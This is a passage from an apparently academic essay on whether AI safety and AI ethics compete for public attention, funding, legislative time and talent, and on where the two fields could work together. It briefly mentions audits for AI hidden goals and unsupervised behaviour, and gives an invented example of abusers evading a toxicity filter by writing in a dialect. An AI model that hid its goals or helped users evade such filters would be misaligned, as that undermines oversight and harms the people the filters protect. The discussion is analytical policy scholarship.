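If all four are true, journalists, funders and governments should give the speculative risks much less attention and money. The first three are claims about how attention and money move, so researchers can test them against evidence. The fourth depends on how likely a catastrophe is. If nobody could ever lose control of an AI system, money spent on preventing that would be wasted even if none of it came from AI ethics. But AI safety might deserve the resources if the danger is large, even if AI ethics lost some as a result. Häggström therefore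 thinks whether the risk is real may matter more than whether one field takes resources from the other.

Few critics defend all four premises. The clearest defence of the first is in Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), where four researchers argue that people and institutions have limited attention. People also take cues from each other about what to attend to, so public debate gathers around a few topics. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender defend the second in Scientific American, writing that research reports from AI companies misdirect regulators towards imaginary scenarios.

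The best-known version of this argument, Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* (2023), gives two reasons. The first is that the idea of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. The second is that a narrow group of executives and technologists comes to dominate the debate while other communities are left out. Both could be true even if attention to AI's harms were unlimited, because they concern who benefits from the debate and who takes part in it.

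Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found little support for either reason. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the growing fear. Executives have also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, usually by playing risks down. These alternative explanations are plausible, but Swoboda and colleagues did not test them against the critics' explanation. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

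Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres make a broader case in the 2024 paper on which DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* is based. TESCREAL is an acronym for seven futurist movements, including effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres connect these movements to the drive to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they argue that billionaires have put tens of billions of dollars into the movements. That figure covers all seven, so it does not show how much AI safety received. The billionaires include Marc Andreessen, who thinks excessive concern about safety is the main danger.

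Loi and colleagues make a more philosophical version of the argument in AlgorithmWatch's September 2025 paper. They accept that the two kinds of work could inform each other, but think this becomes impossible when people compare risks by multiplying probability by the number of lives at stake, because even a 1% chance of losing countless future generations then outweighs any violation of rights today. Häggström would put less emphasis on future generations, since everyone alive now is at risk too. That would not make the comparison much more even, because a 1% chance of killing eight billion people is still 80 million expected deaths. Loi and colleagues' deeper objection is that rights are not quantities that a large enough number can outweigh. This objection would apply to some safety funders' reasoning even if AI ethics had never lost any money.

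A common reply to the fourth premise is that the greater a possible harm is, the less likely it has to be to deserve serious attention. The title of *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a critique of the *Nature* editorial, sums up this reply.

### The opposite complaint

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a pioneer of AI safety, has made the opposite complaint. He expected "ethical" discussion to do more harm than good, as a "cheap, easy, attention-grabbing distraction" from the technical problems that decide whether advanced AI turns out well. He compared AI to a bridge, saying that everyone agrees a bridge should not fall down and kill people, and that the hard part is building one that stays up.

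His argument has the same structure as the critics', except that technical work is what loses out. The parallel is only partial, though, because he seems to have meant discussion about the ethics of extremely capable systems rather than audits of hiring software.

Häggström found that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethics, though he had expected the two fields to accuse each other about equally. Safety researchers he spoke to resented ethicists' insistence that talk of AI safety was harmful, but almost never the work ethicists did. He also discusses Geoffrey Hinton's remark that being replaced by smarter machines was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Hinton added that bias and discrimination were happening now and needed urgent action, but Häggström says Gebru and Torres cut that part when they quoted Hinton.

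Häggström is probably right about public complaints, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's count of confrontational papers supports his view. But Häggström relied on his reading and conversations, and he says he sympathizes mostly with AI safety.

The number of complaints is also a poor guide to which field is losing resources. Researchers whose field is in the headlines have less reason to complain about a lack of attention. A foundation that considers discrimination less important than extinction can fund other work without ever calling AI ethics a distraction. Loi and colleagues worry about priorities of this kind, which a search for hostile remarks would miss.

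### How growth in one field could help the other

Häggström uses a simple model to explain why attention to one field could either help or hurt another. Fields A and B both belong to a larger field, C. For example, A could be AI safety, B AI ethics, and C all systematic thinking about AI's effects on society. If C has a fixed amount of attention, anything A gains comes from B. But publicity for A might convince people that C is important, and some of the new attention could reach B.

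To compare the cases, suppose field A gains *g* units of attention. For each of those units, field B loses *d* units and receives *s* units of new attention, so B's attention changes by (*s* − *d*) × *g*.

| Case | Loss (*d*) | Spillover (*s*) | Change in B when A gains 20 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pool | 1 | 0 | −20 |
| Separate pools | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spillover larger than loss | 0.25 | 0.40 | +3 |
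| Spillover smaller than loss | 0.25 | 0.10 | −3 |

In the third case, AI ethics loses 5 units to distraction but gains 8, so it still benefits. Most evidence shows only the net change and therefore cannot rule out some distraction.

In the third case, people can also disagree about whether a field has lost. If both fields start with 50 units, AI ethics ends with 53, but its share falls from 50% to 43%. A research group with salaries to pay cares mostly about the amount. A campaigner seeking parliamentary time may care more about the share, since the hours are limited. We cannot tell from the model which case is the real one. A similar question arises in climate policy, where people worry that research on one remedy will weaken support for another.

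### What happens to public concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the largest test so far, three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most in the United States and the rest in the United Kingdom. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would all read alike.

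Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. If the distraction argument applied to people's worries, those who had read about catastrophe should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change after catastrophe headlines | Adjusted P-value |
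|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | First | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability, 1 to 5 | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low P-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the P-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Six of the seven changes were increases, though only one was statistically significant. The seventh was a fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05. That fall deserves some weight, but the larger third experiment did not replicate it. A rough calculation from the third experiment's figures puts the true effect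 on impact between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so a large fall seems unlikely.

Participants in the third experiment also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. This is fairly good evidence that reading about extinction does not stop people worrying about bias or job losses, at least in the short term. However, reading a few headlines in one sitting is very different from following months of news coverage.

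A more basic limitation is that people can rate both extinction and discrimination ten out of ten, while an editor has to choose what goes on the front page. The first two experiments included a ranking question, which is closer to such a choice, but the published conclusion depends on the ratings. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems, which is more cautious than the paper's title. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the study, concludes that people should generally assume that claims of distraction are false. The experiments do not support such a general conclusion, because they did not measure how people divide money or time.

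Friedrich asked a similar question in a 2023 survey of students, which received 82 responses. He found that students were more supportive of action on AI ethics when he first drew their attention to AI safety. Concern about AI safety and concern about AI bias had a correlation of 0.28, but with so few responses, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.47.

Friedrich varied which topic came first and compared three measures: how important people thought the other problem was, whether they supported policy on it, and whether they supported research funding for it. Neither order lowered concern on any measure. The only significant effect was that people asked about AI safety first were more supportive of policy against AI bias. If the six comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce at least one significant result about a quarter of the time. People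 who have just called AI dangerous may also want their next answer to sound consistent. The survey is consistent with Hoes and Gilardi's results but adds little to them.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that concern about AI rises when messages focus on jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, warnings about extinction probably neither take many active supporters away from AI ethics nor bring it many new ones.

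### Searches, news and laws

The risk of extinction from AI became a major news story in the spring of 2023. Later that year, Erich Grunewald tried to find out what effect this had, which a survey cannot show, by comparing several measures of attention before and after. Häggström cites his results as evidence against the distraction argument, as do Swoboda and colleagues.

Grunewald looked at Google searches for fourteen subjects connected with AI ethics, including algorithmic bias and several researchers and organisations. Searches for eleven increased. But ChatGPT had made people more interested in almost everything about AI, so he used a statistical model to separate the effect of interest in extinction from the effect of interest in AI generally.

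For ten of the fourteen subjects, the estimated effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Greater interest in extinction was associated with more searches for Emily Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, an organisation that campaigns against biased AI, and with slightly fewer searches for copyright and "AI ethics". The decrease for "AI ethics" was only about a tenth of a standard deviation, but that search term is the most relevant to the question. All these estimates depend on the assumption that no other event affected both kinds of search, which is unlikely in a year with so much AI news. Even the increase for Bender is ambiguous, because people may have looked her up as a critic of extinction warnings without learning anything about discrimination.

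Several prominent AI ethics researchers also gained Twitter followers faster during and after the spring. Follower counts and searches suggest public interest, but they don't measure newspaper coverage. Testing the claim about media coverage would require tracking how many articles covered each kind of harm over several years, and preferably how prominently.

Legislative time is closer to a fixed pool, since a parliament can debate only so many bills. Swoboda and colleagues point out that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. He signed a different bill on catastrophic risk in 2025, so the veto was not a lasting choice between the two kinds of harm. Signatures and vetoes also don't measure the time spent, since legislators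 can work for months on a bill that never becomes law. Nobody has counted what else they might have passed in that time.

The critics' strongest example is the AI safety summit that the British government held in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth combined democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with current harms. That division of work is reasonable, but only if those other bodies do deal with those harms.

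Loi and colleagues also worry about who advises legislators. In 2022, a fellowship programme run by Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI. The placement gave the foundation a route to influence, but it does not show that the Senate dropped work on discrimination as a result.

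### Whether the same donors would pay for both

The idea that the two fields compete for resources is older than the arguments of 2023. In *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, Krakovna (2018) considered media attention, funding and talent separately. She thought most donors who funded work on advanced AI, such as Open Philanthropy and Elon Musk, would not otherwise have paid for work on current systems. She described the funding as "more like two growing pies that don't overlap very much".

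She was more worried about the media, because she thought most articles about advanced AI were alarmist and had led researchers to dismiss a caricature of the problem. She would have been happy for journalists to stop writing about superintelligence and cover the safety and ethics of existing systems instead. This is another reason to doubt that safety researchers always wanted the attention that critics resented.

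The donors' later choices mostly support her on funding. Loi and colleagues, citing a 2023 overview, say that Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021, and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. It also gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, almost four times as much per year. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so Ford may have planned some of the 2023 funding before the open letters. Still, two of the most prominent critics of AI safety kept their funding when extinction risk made the news.

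Larger commitments followed in November 2023, when ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms and its effects on society. In October 2025, ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, committed $500 million over five years to a new coalition, Humanity AI. Open Philanthropy's $336 million is a total of past grants for a narrower kind of research, so it is not directly comparable with the coalition's $500 million. The coalition also covers education, culture and work, so only part of its money is likely to reach AI ethics researchers.

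Whether one field takes money from the other depends on where each donor would otherwise have given. If Coefficient Giving stopped funding AI safety, it might well give more to its other causes, such as global health, rather than to hiring audits. Ford might similarly move its AI money to work on some other form of inequality. A few donors fund both fields. Krakovna notes that the Future of Life Institute's first grant programme also supported work on AI's economic and legal effects.

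The two fields are more likely to compete for government money. British and Canadian government institutes support the Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems aligned with people's goals. If a science ministry's spending on AI research is fixed until the next budget, money it gives to that project can't go to research on discrimination.

Companies also divide a limited number of jobs between the two kinds of work. Loi and colleagues examined job advertisements at Anthropic and OpenAI on 29 August 2025 and found fewer research jobs on societal effects than on catastrophic risks. They approved of the companies prioritizing chemical, biological and nuclear risks, but thought substantial resources were going to more speculative scenarios. Advertisements from one day do not show that a company would have hired more people to study discrimination if it had been less worried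 about losing control of AI.

In 2018, Krakovna thought competition for talent was negligible because the safety field was tiny and attracted different people. Both reasons are weaker now that training programmes bring many newcomers into AI safety. Someone with a doctorate in machine learning could often work in either field, and might choose the one that offers a larger salary or an easier visa. None of the three studies of attention followed researchers' careers, so they don't show how often this happens.

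| Resource | Hoes and Gilardi | Friedrich | Grunewald |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public concern | Ratings after reading headlines | Students' answers | Searches and followers, as indirect signs |
| Media coverage | No | No | No count of articles |
| Legislative time | No | Support for policy only | Policies and bills, but not time spent |
| Grants | No | Support for research funding only | Selected grants to three organisations |
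| Talent | No | No | No |

The evidence against crowding out is therefore best for public concern, suggestive for grants, and weak or missing for the rest.

Swoboda and colleagues similarly conclude that the claims of distraction are largely unsupported, but they allow for some trade-offs. For example, a regulator worried about discrimination might require companies to remove biased material from their training data, while one worried about existential risk might consider this ineffective and put its effort elsewhere. A limited budget could force such a choice even without hostility between the fields.

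### What this means for organisation

If further research found no crowding out of any kind, AI ethics researchers would have one less reason to keep their distance from AI safety. They could share a conference or publish a joint paper without fear of helping a rival take their funding. Researchers could still have good reasons to stay apart, such as different standards of evidence. Funders would still have to decide how to divide new money, since both fields could grow while the more important one was neglected.

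Such a finding would not make it safe to merge their funding, either. If the pools are separate today, that is partly because different donors control them. A joint fund with a fixed budget would make the first premise of the distraction argument true, even if it was false before. Its managers would have to weigh a test for hidden goals against a test for hiring bias, and Loi and colleagues' worry about calculations in which preventing extinction always takes priority would become a practical problem. The same applies to a regulator that has one team of inspectors for both kinds of harm.

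A joint body could reduce this danger by guaranteeing each field a minimum share of its budget or staff. That would protect the smaller field, but it would stop the body from moving people quickly if one risk turned out to be much worse than expected. Where donors are already separate, the fields can avoid this problem by keeping their own funds and paying jointly only for work that both want.

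## The case for joint work

If AI safety and AI ethics keep separate funds and pay jointly only for work that both want, someone has to identify that work. Supporters of joint work give three kinds of reasons, which justify very different arrangements.

The two fields may need to answer the same research question, which would justify a joint paper, or a joint programme if the question will take years. Merging the fields would be justified only if most of their questions overlapped, or if neither could answer its own questions alone. They may also want the same law or standard, which they can draft and lobby for together without doing joint research. If they share a political interest, such as defeating a common opponent, they can campaign together without sharing journals, students or standards of evidence.

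### Shared problems

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that people who worry about the long term should follow work on privacy and bias, because the policies, collaborations and research directions formed now could affect what happens much later. They added that people who work on present problems could use long-term researchers' forecasts and contingency planning. This is a good reason for the two groups to read each other's papers, but a weaker reason to write papers together, since an ethicist can use a forecast without having helped to make it.

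Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, went further and argued that some technical problems are the same for both. Baum (2016) compared a drone that kills civilians while hunting terrorists with a superintelligence that is meant to work on the stock market but physically attacks people. Each machine causes harm as a side effect of pursuing another goal, but the two may need different solutions. The drone might kill civilians because it cannot tell them from fighters, in which case better image recognition would help. It would not help with a superintelligence, which would have no trouble telling them apart.

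Safety researchers have also tried to rank ethics research by its value for preventing extinction. Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, scored ten established areas by how helpful work in each would be for preventing risks as serious as human extinction, though he called the scores "entirely subjective".

| Research area | Helpfulness to existential safety (out of 10) | Neglect in 2020 (out of 10) |
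|---|---|---|
| Accountability in machine learning | 8 | 7 |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 8 | 6 |
| Computational social choice (combining many people's preferences) | 7 | 5 |
| Fairness in machine learning | 6 | 3 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 4 |
| Avoiding side effects | 4 | 5 |
| Agent foundations (the mathematical theory of agents) | 3 | 8 |
| Training several agents together | 2 | 4 |
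| Learning people's preferences | 1 | 1 |
| Robustness to changed conditions | 1 | 3 |

Critch ranked accountability and fairness, which gave the FAccT conference part of its name, above several subjects that safety researchers regard as their own. One reason is that fairness and accountability concern many people. Alignment research usually considers one person and one AI system, which Critch thought inadequate for a world with many of each.

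His other reason is more political. He uses "governance demand" to mean public pressure on developers, such as the demand that AI be fair or not lead to human extinction. A company can reply that nobody knows how to meet the demand. That reply is hard to refute if the necessary methods are ten years away, but few people will believe it if researchers have already published them. A company that complies gives regulators evidence against rivals who say compliance is impossible. Fairness research therefore helps establish that society can make demands of AI developers, which would also matter for preventing extinction.

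This depends on whether success with one demand carries over to the next. A government that learns to enforce bias tests gains staff and confidence. But a company might accept cheap bias tests hoping to avoid limits on its most dangerous training runs. Fairness researchers could object to the ranking itself, because it values their work by how well that work serves somebody else's priority. A funder who followed the table would put three other areas ahead of fairness, no matter how many job applicants faced discrimination. Critch's reasoning about governance demands seems to me more useful than the scores, which are one person's view from before ChatGPT.

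Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for shared problems in the literature. They had a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, read the 163 papers that engaged with the other field or combined its concerns with their own. The model labelled the risks and remedies in each paper and sorted 94 labels into 15 themes. From these, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh identified five openings for joint research:

- What evaluations can prove. About three quarters of the papers from each field discuss this. Ethics researchers complain that many benchmarks never define what they measure. Safety researchers have found that a probe meant to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true may be detecting whether it contains a negation.
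- How safeguards interact. Both fields accept that technical protections work only under certain conditions, but they disagree about the conditions.
- How to govern openly released models. Many papers concentrate on misuse, and a few also ask who controls AI and who can afford it.
- Whether many AI systems are safe together. Only six papers discuss this.
- How to bring public oversight into the race between developers. The papers mostly agree that competition weakens precautions, and disagree about whether anyone could enforce cooperation.

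Nobody compared the model's labels with an independent judgement, so the smaller counts are rough. The openings are more useful as a list of research questions than as a measure of how much the fields agree.

To estimate the dangers posed by many AI systems, both fields need to know how closely the systems' failures are linked. Critch calculated that to be just 55% sure that a million AI operations will all avoid some disaster, each operation has to be 99.99994% safe. The simplest version of this calculation treats the operations as independent. Ethics researchers worry instead that systems built from the same components may all fail in the same way. If every employer in a town screens applicants with the same model, someone it wrongly rejects has nowhere else to apply.

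### A filter that treats dialects differently

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give a concrete example involving safeguards, quoting a 2021 paper in which Weidinger and colleagues noted that methods for reducing toxic language had biased models against marginalised groups.

People who label training examples for a toxicity filter may mark harmless remarks in a minority dialect as offensive if they don't know the dialect. A filter trained on their labels then treats the dialect itself as a sign of toxicity. In an invented example, a company runs such a filter on 10,000 messages, of which 1,000 are in the dialect, and 5% of the messages in each group are toxic.

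| | Standard English | Minority dialect | All messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic messages | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Toxic messages blocked | 405 (90%) | 45 (90%) | 450 (90%) |
| Harmless messages | 8,550 | 950 | 9,500 |
| Harmless messages blocked | 171 (2%) | 190 (20%) | 361 (3.8%) |

The filter blocks a fifth of the harmless messages written in the dialect, ten times the rate for everyone else. Of the 235 dialect messages it blocks, 190 are harmless. Anyone who looks only at the last column will miss this and think the filter works well, since that column shows it stopping nine toxic messages in ten and rarely blocking a harmless one.

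The obvious fix is to make the filter less strict with the dialect. Suppose it then blocks only 19 harmless dialect messages but catches 30 of the 50 toxic ones instead of 45. That lets through 171 more harmless messages and 15 more toxic ones, some of which may be aimed at the dialect's own speakers. Even more abuse could get through, because people can learn to write it in the dialect to evade the filter. A fairness researcher who measured errors on ordinary messages would miss this evasion, while a security researcher who measured only successful attacks would miss the 190 harmless messages that the stricter filter blocked.

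A joint team could measure both kinds of error for each dialect, first with ordinary users and then with people trying to beat the filter. It might also find a fix that avoids the trade-off between the two errors. If the company hired raters who spoke the dialect, for example, their labels could help the filter catch more abuse and block fewer harmless messages. Other conflicts are harder to remove. Ghazi and colleagues, whom Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also quote, proved that learning both robustly and privately is harder than doing either alone.

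Toxic language is a typical concern of AI ethics, so this case sets two ethical aims against each other. A filter against requests for help with biological weapons could create a similar conflict between the two fields if it refused biology students more often when they wrote in non-standard English. In that case, 15 extra missed messages might be far too many.

Attacking such a filter takes expertise in adversarial robustness, but none of Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's 59 bridging papers or 32 confrontational papers covers that subject. Papers that engage with the other field also offer methods for reducing unfairness somewhat less often than other papers do (18% to 25%, compared with 30%), although that difference may be due to chance.

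A paper that measured how a filter treats dialects could still count as disengaged if it never mentioned the relation between safety and ethics. Joint work on such filters needs only a few people with the right skills and a reason to meet. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes a two-day meeting in November 2023 where safety researchers talked with researchers on fairness and accountability, and neither group had to give up its own conferences to attend.

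### Shared remedies

Two fields can support the same measure without having studied a problem together. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2018) proposed that presentists and futurists stop arguing about which kind of AI deserves attention. He wanted to replace that division with one between "societalists", who develop AI for its effects on society, and "intellectualists", who develop it for its own sake.

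The two factions would work together on norms, policy and technical research. For norms, Baum suggested starting with present issues such as discrimination, because AI researchers take these more seriously than speculation about the future. Once researchers were used to asking how their work affected society, they would keep asking as systems became more powerful, and some would think further about ethics and come to care about future generations. Policy would develop similarly, since rules for existing AI require lawyers who understand the technology and governments that employ experts in it, and both would be useful later. For technical research, Baum's example was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei said had won praise from both factions.

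Baum's plan makes present harms secondary, since work on them is valued partly for recruiting people who may later worry about long-term risk. An ethics researcher could welcome the recruits and still see this as mild co-optation, in which one field adopts another's concerns for its own purposes. The new dividing line is also hard to apply, because few AI companies would admit to developing AI for its own sake.

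In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) propose something more modest, an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on what to do while disagreeing about why. The idea comes from constitutional law, and their best-known example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Such an agreement makes sense when both sides want to address an urgent practical issue but their underlying disagreement is relatively intractable, either because nobody can settle it soon or because there is too little time to try.

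Stix and Maas sketch four areas where joint work might succeed: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, the regulation of military AI, protection of public debate against disinformation, and limits on hidden ways of steering people's behaviour. One person might support the last of these because they object to companies that profit from manipulating their customers, and another because they fear that a future government could use the same tools to make its own values permanent. Stix and Maas don't want the two communities to merge, but they think policymakers are more likely to listen to a united group than to several competing ones, partly because of what happened with earlier technologies.

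Stix and Maas acknowledge that such agreements can fail. People who never discussed their reasons don't know how far their agreement extends, so it may collapse when AI changes and raises a new question. An early deal on one policy can also cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better one. The worst outcome is false consensus, in which the parties agree on a phrase such as "responsible AI development" but understand it differently. To avoid this, Stix and Maas propose agreeing on something as concrete as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

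### Independent audits

Independent audits of AI companies are a good test of this advice. Sætra and Danaher say that even bitter opponents might cooperate on audits of algorithms. Both fields have reasons to distrust companies that test their own products. Ethics researchers want to know whether a system discriminates, and want the people it harms to be able to prove it. Safety researchers fear that a company racing its rivals will overlook a dangerous capability or a hidden goal. Wang (2024) points out in *Contesting AI Safety* that the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* already dealt with both independent audits and discrimination under the heading of safe and effective systems.

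Audits seem to meet both of Stix and Maas's conditions. Researchers are unlikely to settle soon how probable a catastrophe is, and companies won't stop releasing systems in the meantime. The two fields could therefore agree that auditors should be independent of the company, have a legal right of access and report to a public authority. That agreement would be harder to maintain once somebody had to write the details. The priorities below are rough, and individual researchers will differ.

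| Question | Likely priority in AI ethics | Likely priority in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| What should auditors test? | How the system treats different groups in real use | Dangerous capabilities, hidden goals, behaviour when unsupervised |
| When? | Repeatedly after release | Before release, and perhaps before the company's own staff use the system |
| What do they need to see? | Decisions about real people, and complaints | The model, its training records and the test environment |
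| What should they publish? | Enough for the people affected to challenge a decision | Less, where the details would help an attacker |
| What should follow a failure? | Correction and compensation | A delay, or an end to training |

A law that required only "independent audits" would leave all of this open, and the company or the regulator could choose the cheapest version. The resulting audit might satisfy only one of the fields that had campaigned for it, or neither. A safer proposal would include both fields' lists of tests, with separate auditors and guaranteed time for each. The agreement would still be incompletely theorised, since neither field would have to accept the other's reasons for its list.

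The literature suggests that the two fields have barely started joint work on public oversight. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's analysis, 13 of the 38 bridging papers from AI safety discuss what public oversight needs, including audits and incident reports, compared with only 1 of the 21 from AI ethics. Ethics researchers do seem to care about the subject, since 7 of their 26 confrontational papers discuss it and the field has a long record of work on auditing for bias. But they seem to raise oversight more often when arguing with AI safety than when looking for common ground.

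### Open model weights

Agreement may be impossible on some measures. Once a company releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can run and modify the model, and the company cannot take it back. This gives people worried about catastrophic misuse a strong reason to oppose the release of very capable models, but people worried about concentrated power have a reason to support it, because a few companies would otherwise decide who may use or examine the technology.

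The dispute over open release only roughly follows the division between the fields, since Bristow and colleagues found people on both sides within each group. Some ethics researchers doubt that open release gives power to those who lack it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote Varshney, who warns that open access may be "colonial" if using the model costs too much.

An agreement on open weights would have to fall somewhere between full release and secrecy. A company could release a model in stages, or give outside researchers access to the weights without publishing them. That would satisfy someone who mainly wants independent research, but not someone who objects to the company choosing the researchers. An alliance of the two fields would probably have to leave open weights out of its programme and let its members campaign against each other on the issue.

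### Shared political interests

A broader argument for alliance is that a small number of companies decide how AI develops, while everyone else bears the risk. On this view, it hardly matters politically whether their systems are crude programs that people trust too much or are close to superintelligence. In both cases the companies can do harm because nobody holds them to account, so both fields should support closer scrutiny, legal liability and slower development. They could put off their disagreement about how capable AI is, since settling it would not change what they should do now.

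I think this is right about scrutiny and liability, which would be useful under either description of AI. It is less convincing about slower development. Stopping a whole line of research might be reasonable if there is a serious chance of extinction, but if the worst likely harms are discrimination and fraud, it might be better to regulate particular uses and keep the benefits of the rest. The right policy depends partly on the size of the danger, so the allies would have to return to the argument they had put off. Also, not all of AI's harms come from unaccountable companies. A well-supervised public agency could still build a biased benefits system or lose control of an AI agent.

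In the 2026 version of his chapter, Häggström argues that if there has to be a conflict, it would make more sense for the two fields to join forces against the accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. The fields would first have to overcome a lot of hostility. His 2024 version opens with a talk by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had thought that "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant roughly the same thing until he learned that the two communities "despise each other".

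A common opponent gives the two fields a good reason to work together against a bill that would remove all controls on AI. It helps less with writing a new bill, because people who reject the same thing can want very different replacements. The opponent can also divide them, since an ethics researcher worried about corporate power may find an accelerationist who supports open weights more sympathetic than a safety researcher who wants the weights kept private.

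Sætra and Danaher try to make room for cooperation by separating the question of how large a particular risk is from the question of what happens politically when people talk about it. For the first question, they recommend the methods that companies use to manage risk. A risk matrix places each danger by its likelihood and impact. In their illustration, human extinction caused by runaway AI has a low likelihood and a very high impact, while discrimination is extremely likely but has a smaller total impact. An organisation can then tolerate a risk, reduce it, transfer it or stop the activity that causes it. They compare this with a chemicals company that has to prevent spills this year and also replace a business model that depends on carbon, where the board would not consider either task a distraction from the other.

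The method at least requires people to say which risks they accept and what they would do about them. It cannot settle where extinction belongs in the matrix, which is much of the dispute. Someone also has to choose the scale, and measuring impact by the number of deaths makes discrimination look small from the start. Sætra and Danaher acknowledge that some people regard any measurement of risk as political.

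They also doubt that the harshest critics would take part. Emily Bender has said that people worried about existential risk are "not natural allies" of those who work on present harms. Reactions to the public statements of 2023 showed how far the distrust went. Sætra and Danaher list Bender, Timnit Gebru, Safiya Umoja Noble, Meredith Whittaker and Deborah Raji among the critics. Joanna Bryson called the one-sentence statement on extinction an attempt to interfere with regulation. Ryan Calo objected on different grounds, writing that if AI threatened humanity, it would do so by speeding up inequality, the decline of reliable information and the exploitation of natural resources. That is close to Kasirzadeh's account of how smaller harms could add up to a catastrophe, so Calo, at least, might have signed a statement with different wording.

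### One name for both

An alliance between the two fields would probably need a shared name, and politicians have tended to use "AI safety" for the concerns of both. On 1 November 2023, during the British safety summit, Vice President Kamala Harris said that the term should cover threats to individuals and communities as well as threats to humanity as a whole. People in both fields have objected to such broad definitions, even though these seem to include their own concerns.

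Chen (2023), of the technology and society research institute Data & Society, noted in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* that many people applauded Harris for mentioning current harms, but that her speech still tied policy to "safe AI". Officials may cite the harms that AI ethics researchers describe while ignoring the questions those researchers ask. For example, engineers can make a system that detects welfare fraud more accurate for every ethnic group, and call it safe, without anyone having asked whether the government should use it.

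The opposite objection is that a wider definition dilutes work on extreme risks. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, the investor Mike Solana says there is an obvious difference between protecting civilisation and making sure an image generator shows enough Muslim women as car mechanics. He was mocking the second aim, but someone who supports both could still worry about dilution. A safety team with twenty goals will probably spend most of its time on failures that happen every week, because customers complain about those and not about catastrophes that have not happened yet.

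Chen and Solana fear opposite results from using "safety" as a broad term, and either could be right in a particular case. If nobody specifies what the term includes, whoever controls the budget decides. A company could protect its research on extreme risks and neglect discrimination, or spend the whole budget on avoiding embarrassing pictures. Separate names and budget lines would reduce both dangers, and the fields could still support the same law.

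Money and status also affect who decides. In July 2023, Lazar and Nelson wrote in *AI safety on whose terms?* that major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing systems. The British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models. Lazar and Nelson thought the prevailing technical agenda could not answer the critical questions, and claimed that only a sociotechnical approach, which studies AI together with the people and institutions around it, could limit the dangers.

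The word "only" seems too strong. A sociotechnical study could show why a company ignored a warning about hidden goals, but someone with technical skills would first have to find those goals. The question in the title is still worth asking about any joint project. If safety researchers bring the money, the computing power and the invitations to government meetings, they can choose the problems and ask ethics researchers to comment at the end. They may do this without intending to, because people naturally begin with the questions they already have.

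The imbalance varies from group to group. The Ford Foundation's grants gave DAIR and the Algorithmic Justice League money that no safety funder controlled, so they could refuse a bad offer. A small university group without such a grant is in a weaker position. In a joint project on audits, the partners could agree at the start which tests each side chooses, give each side its own budget for them, and allow either to publish a dissenting report. If the partner paid the ethics group's salaries, the group would find it hard to object if the partner dropped the tests for discrimination.

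## The comparison with climate research

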